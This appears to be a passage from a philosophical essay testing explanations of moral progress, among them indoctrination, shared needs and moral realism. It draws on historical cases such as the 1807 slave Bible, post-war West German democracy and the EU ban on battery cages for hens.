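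People can sincerely accept a belief that they would reject on reflection. For example, an edition of the Bible printed in London in 1807 for slaves in the British West Indies left out most of the Old Testament, including the Israelites' escape from slavery in Egypt, but kept the instruction that servants should obey their masters. A slave who read this edition might sincerely come to believe that God required him to obey. If he learned what the editors had removed, and why planters would have wanted it removed, he would have good reason to abandon the belief, and his earlier acceptance would not justify his master's power.

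West German support for democracy passes the test, because people kept supporting it after learning where it had come from. The Allies imposed a new political order after 1945, dismissed many Nazi teachers and decided who could publish newspapers. In 1951, only about 2 per cent of West Germans told pollsters that Germany was better off than in any earlier period, but by 1970 about four in five did. Younger Germans learned at school that foreign armies had made the change possible. They could also read critics of the new system, vote against its governments and compare their lives with those of East Germans.

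Prosperity also helped, and passing Williams's test is weaker evidence than it seems, because people judge their upbringing partly by the values it gave them. A cult member may learn that the leaders planned every detail of his education and feel only gratitude. The test also concerns the people who now accept an arrangement, while the forum claim concerns both sides of the original dispute. Even if Germans born in 1950 accept democracy with full knowledge of its history, we still wouldn't know what a committed Nazi in 1945 would have accepted after an evening's explanation. To find out, historians need evidence about people who changed their minds while they were still free to object.

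### Agreement that rests on shared needs

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think it is unlikely that people in a much richer and more technologically advanced future would come to agree about what is good and try to bring it about. They also think the agreement we see today gives little reason to expect this.

Their argument starts from the fact that people with very different values all want health, wealth and freedom. These things are useful for almost any purpose, so agreement about them doesn't show agreement about purposes. In Forethought's example, someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want can both support curing a disease. But with enough technology, the first might aim for a state of pure bliss in which people have hardly any wants left, which the second would find dreadful.

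A defender of the forum claim can accept this. Slaves, mill-workers and wives without property were mostly fighting for health, money and freedom, so an overlap of shared needs would have been large enough to favour them. But the overlap should then shrink as people satisfy those needs. So even if the past three centuries fit the claim perfectly, they could be a poor guide to what happens next.

MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people have practical reasons to agree. Those who express strange moral views lose friends and business, and groups with incompatible values are more likely to fight. Some present agreement is therefore conformity. But conformity can't explain why people settled on one view rather than another. Researchers can also measure part of its effect by comparing what people say in public with their answers to anonymous surveys.

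People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so their views may not have had time to move far apart. If two people start from the same place and walk in directions that differ by one degree, they will be 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and nearly 3 kilometres apart after a hundred miles. MacAskill and Moorhouse also model reflection as a random walk, which would separate the two people more slowly, in proportion to the square root of time.

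Weak extrapolation covers only a short stretch of reflection. Small changes add up over centuries, but people reflect together, reading the same books and answering each other's objections, so their values are less likely to diverge than if they reflected alone. This reply depends on people continuing to talk to each other, and they may choose advisers who never question their basic values, as MacAskill and Moorhouse note politicians already do.

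Finally, agreement on most things may not be enough for a nearly perfect future. Two groups might make the same improvements, beginning with treating curable diseases and reducing extreme poverty, and eventually reach a choice where the best future for one destroys most of what the other values. This is a serious objection to the hope of a nearly perfect future but a weak one to the claim that things have become somewhat better, because societies could make many improvements before they reached that choice.

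MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that moral progress will continue. The liberal trend may have been a single lucky development that would have gone differently if Germany had won the Second World War. Or liberal values may suit industrial economies and lose their advantage when human labour no longer has economic value. Much past progress also depended on groups speaking up for themselves, which chickens and people who don't yet exist can't do.

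A commenter on their forum post was more hopeful. Even if most people never look for the right moral view, a few do, and their slow, steady influence can change the direction of a whole society. Moorhouse worried that bad views might be more persuasive than good ones. The commenter answered that there would still be some push in the right direction as long as persuasiveness and truth were unrelated. Suppose, for example, that 55 of every 100 new moral ideas are improvements. If all of them spread equally well, 55 per cent of the ideas that catch on will be improvements. But if bad ideas spread one and a half times as well as good ones, that share falls to 45 per cent, and most of the changes are for the worse.

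### Direction without convergence

A society can improve morally even if there are no independent moral facts to guide it. In *Moral Teleology*, Sauer argues that certain forces drive societies to improve, and that institutions preserve the gains and pass them on. He also denies that moral realism can explain this progress. If he is right, moral gains should last longest where courts, schools and constitutions protect them, and should disappear when those institutions collapse. The loss of black voting rights in the American South after federal troops withdrew fits this prediction.

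The philosopher Katharina Sodoma doubts that progress has to bring convergence. Two societies can both improve while becoming less alike. Suppose families in two countries neglect their elderly parents. One country gives sons and daughters money and time off work to care for their parents at home. The other builds good public nursing homes, so that daughters no longer have to give up their jobs. People in each country might endorse their own solution on reflection and dislike the other, yet both countries have dealt with a real problem.

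Sauer's view and Sodoma's doubt are compatible if each society improves in its own direction. Convergence is then poor evidence of progress, because societies can converge through conquest or fashion and can progress without converging. This weakens Huemer's argument, but it also makes the forum claim harder to test. Historians would have to work out what people in each society would have wanted, rather than simply combining evidence from a hundred countries.

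Some convergence is still likely wherever societies have to deal with one another. Trade, migration and war create problems that no country can solve alone, so we would expect countries to agree more about treaties and prisoners of war than about family life. Surveys roughly fit this prediction, as national averages have moved furthest apart on homosexuality and how to raise children.

### What each explanation predicts

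Nearly every explanation is compatible with the end of legal slavery, so it is more useful to compare what they predict elsewhere.

| Explanation | What we should see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict favours considered wants (the forum claim) | Opinion moves toward what both sides would accept with better information, and faster where people can speak and organise | Censorship makes no difference |
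| Moral truth (Huemer) | Societies reach the same values as they learn more, even with little contact | Well-informed societies with little contact move steadily apart |
| Self-interest and empathy (Cofnas) | Groups gain rights once they can demand them, and concern for foreigners lags behind | Distant, powerless groups gain as fast as organised ones |
| Usefulness (*Value evolution*) | Norms change when they start to benefit the powerful and change back when they stop | Costly moral changes last for generations |
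| Safety and plenty (Buchanan and Powell) | Concern for outsiders grows in good times and shrinks under threat | Concern stays just as wide through long hardship |
| Cultural drift (Hanson) | Educated people everywhere change together, whether or not the new norms help their societies survive | Separate cultures keep copying the norms that help others survive |
| Indoctrination | Agreement follows control of schools and the press | People keep their views after learning how they acquired them |
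| Shared needs (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | Agreement weakens as people satisfy their basic needs | Rich and secure people with different starting values come to share ultimate aims |

Hens are a harder test than slaves, because they can't organise and most voters gain nothing from treating them better. Since 2012, the European Union has banned the barren wire cages in which most of its laying hens used to live, although the ban made eggs more expensive to produce. Self-interest and usefulness do not easily explain the ban. Empathy, moral truth and the safety of European life could all explain it, and so could the forum claim, if allies can speak for animals. But over the same decades, the number of animals in factory farms worldwide has grown enormously, as we would expect from self-interest. To tell the remaining explanations apart, researchers would have to find out whether people change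 their minds when they learn how hens live, and whether they keep paying for better conditions when money is short.
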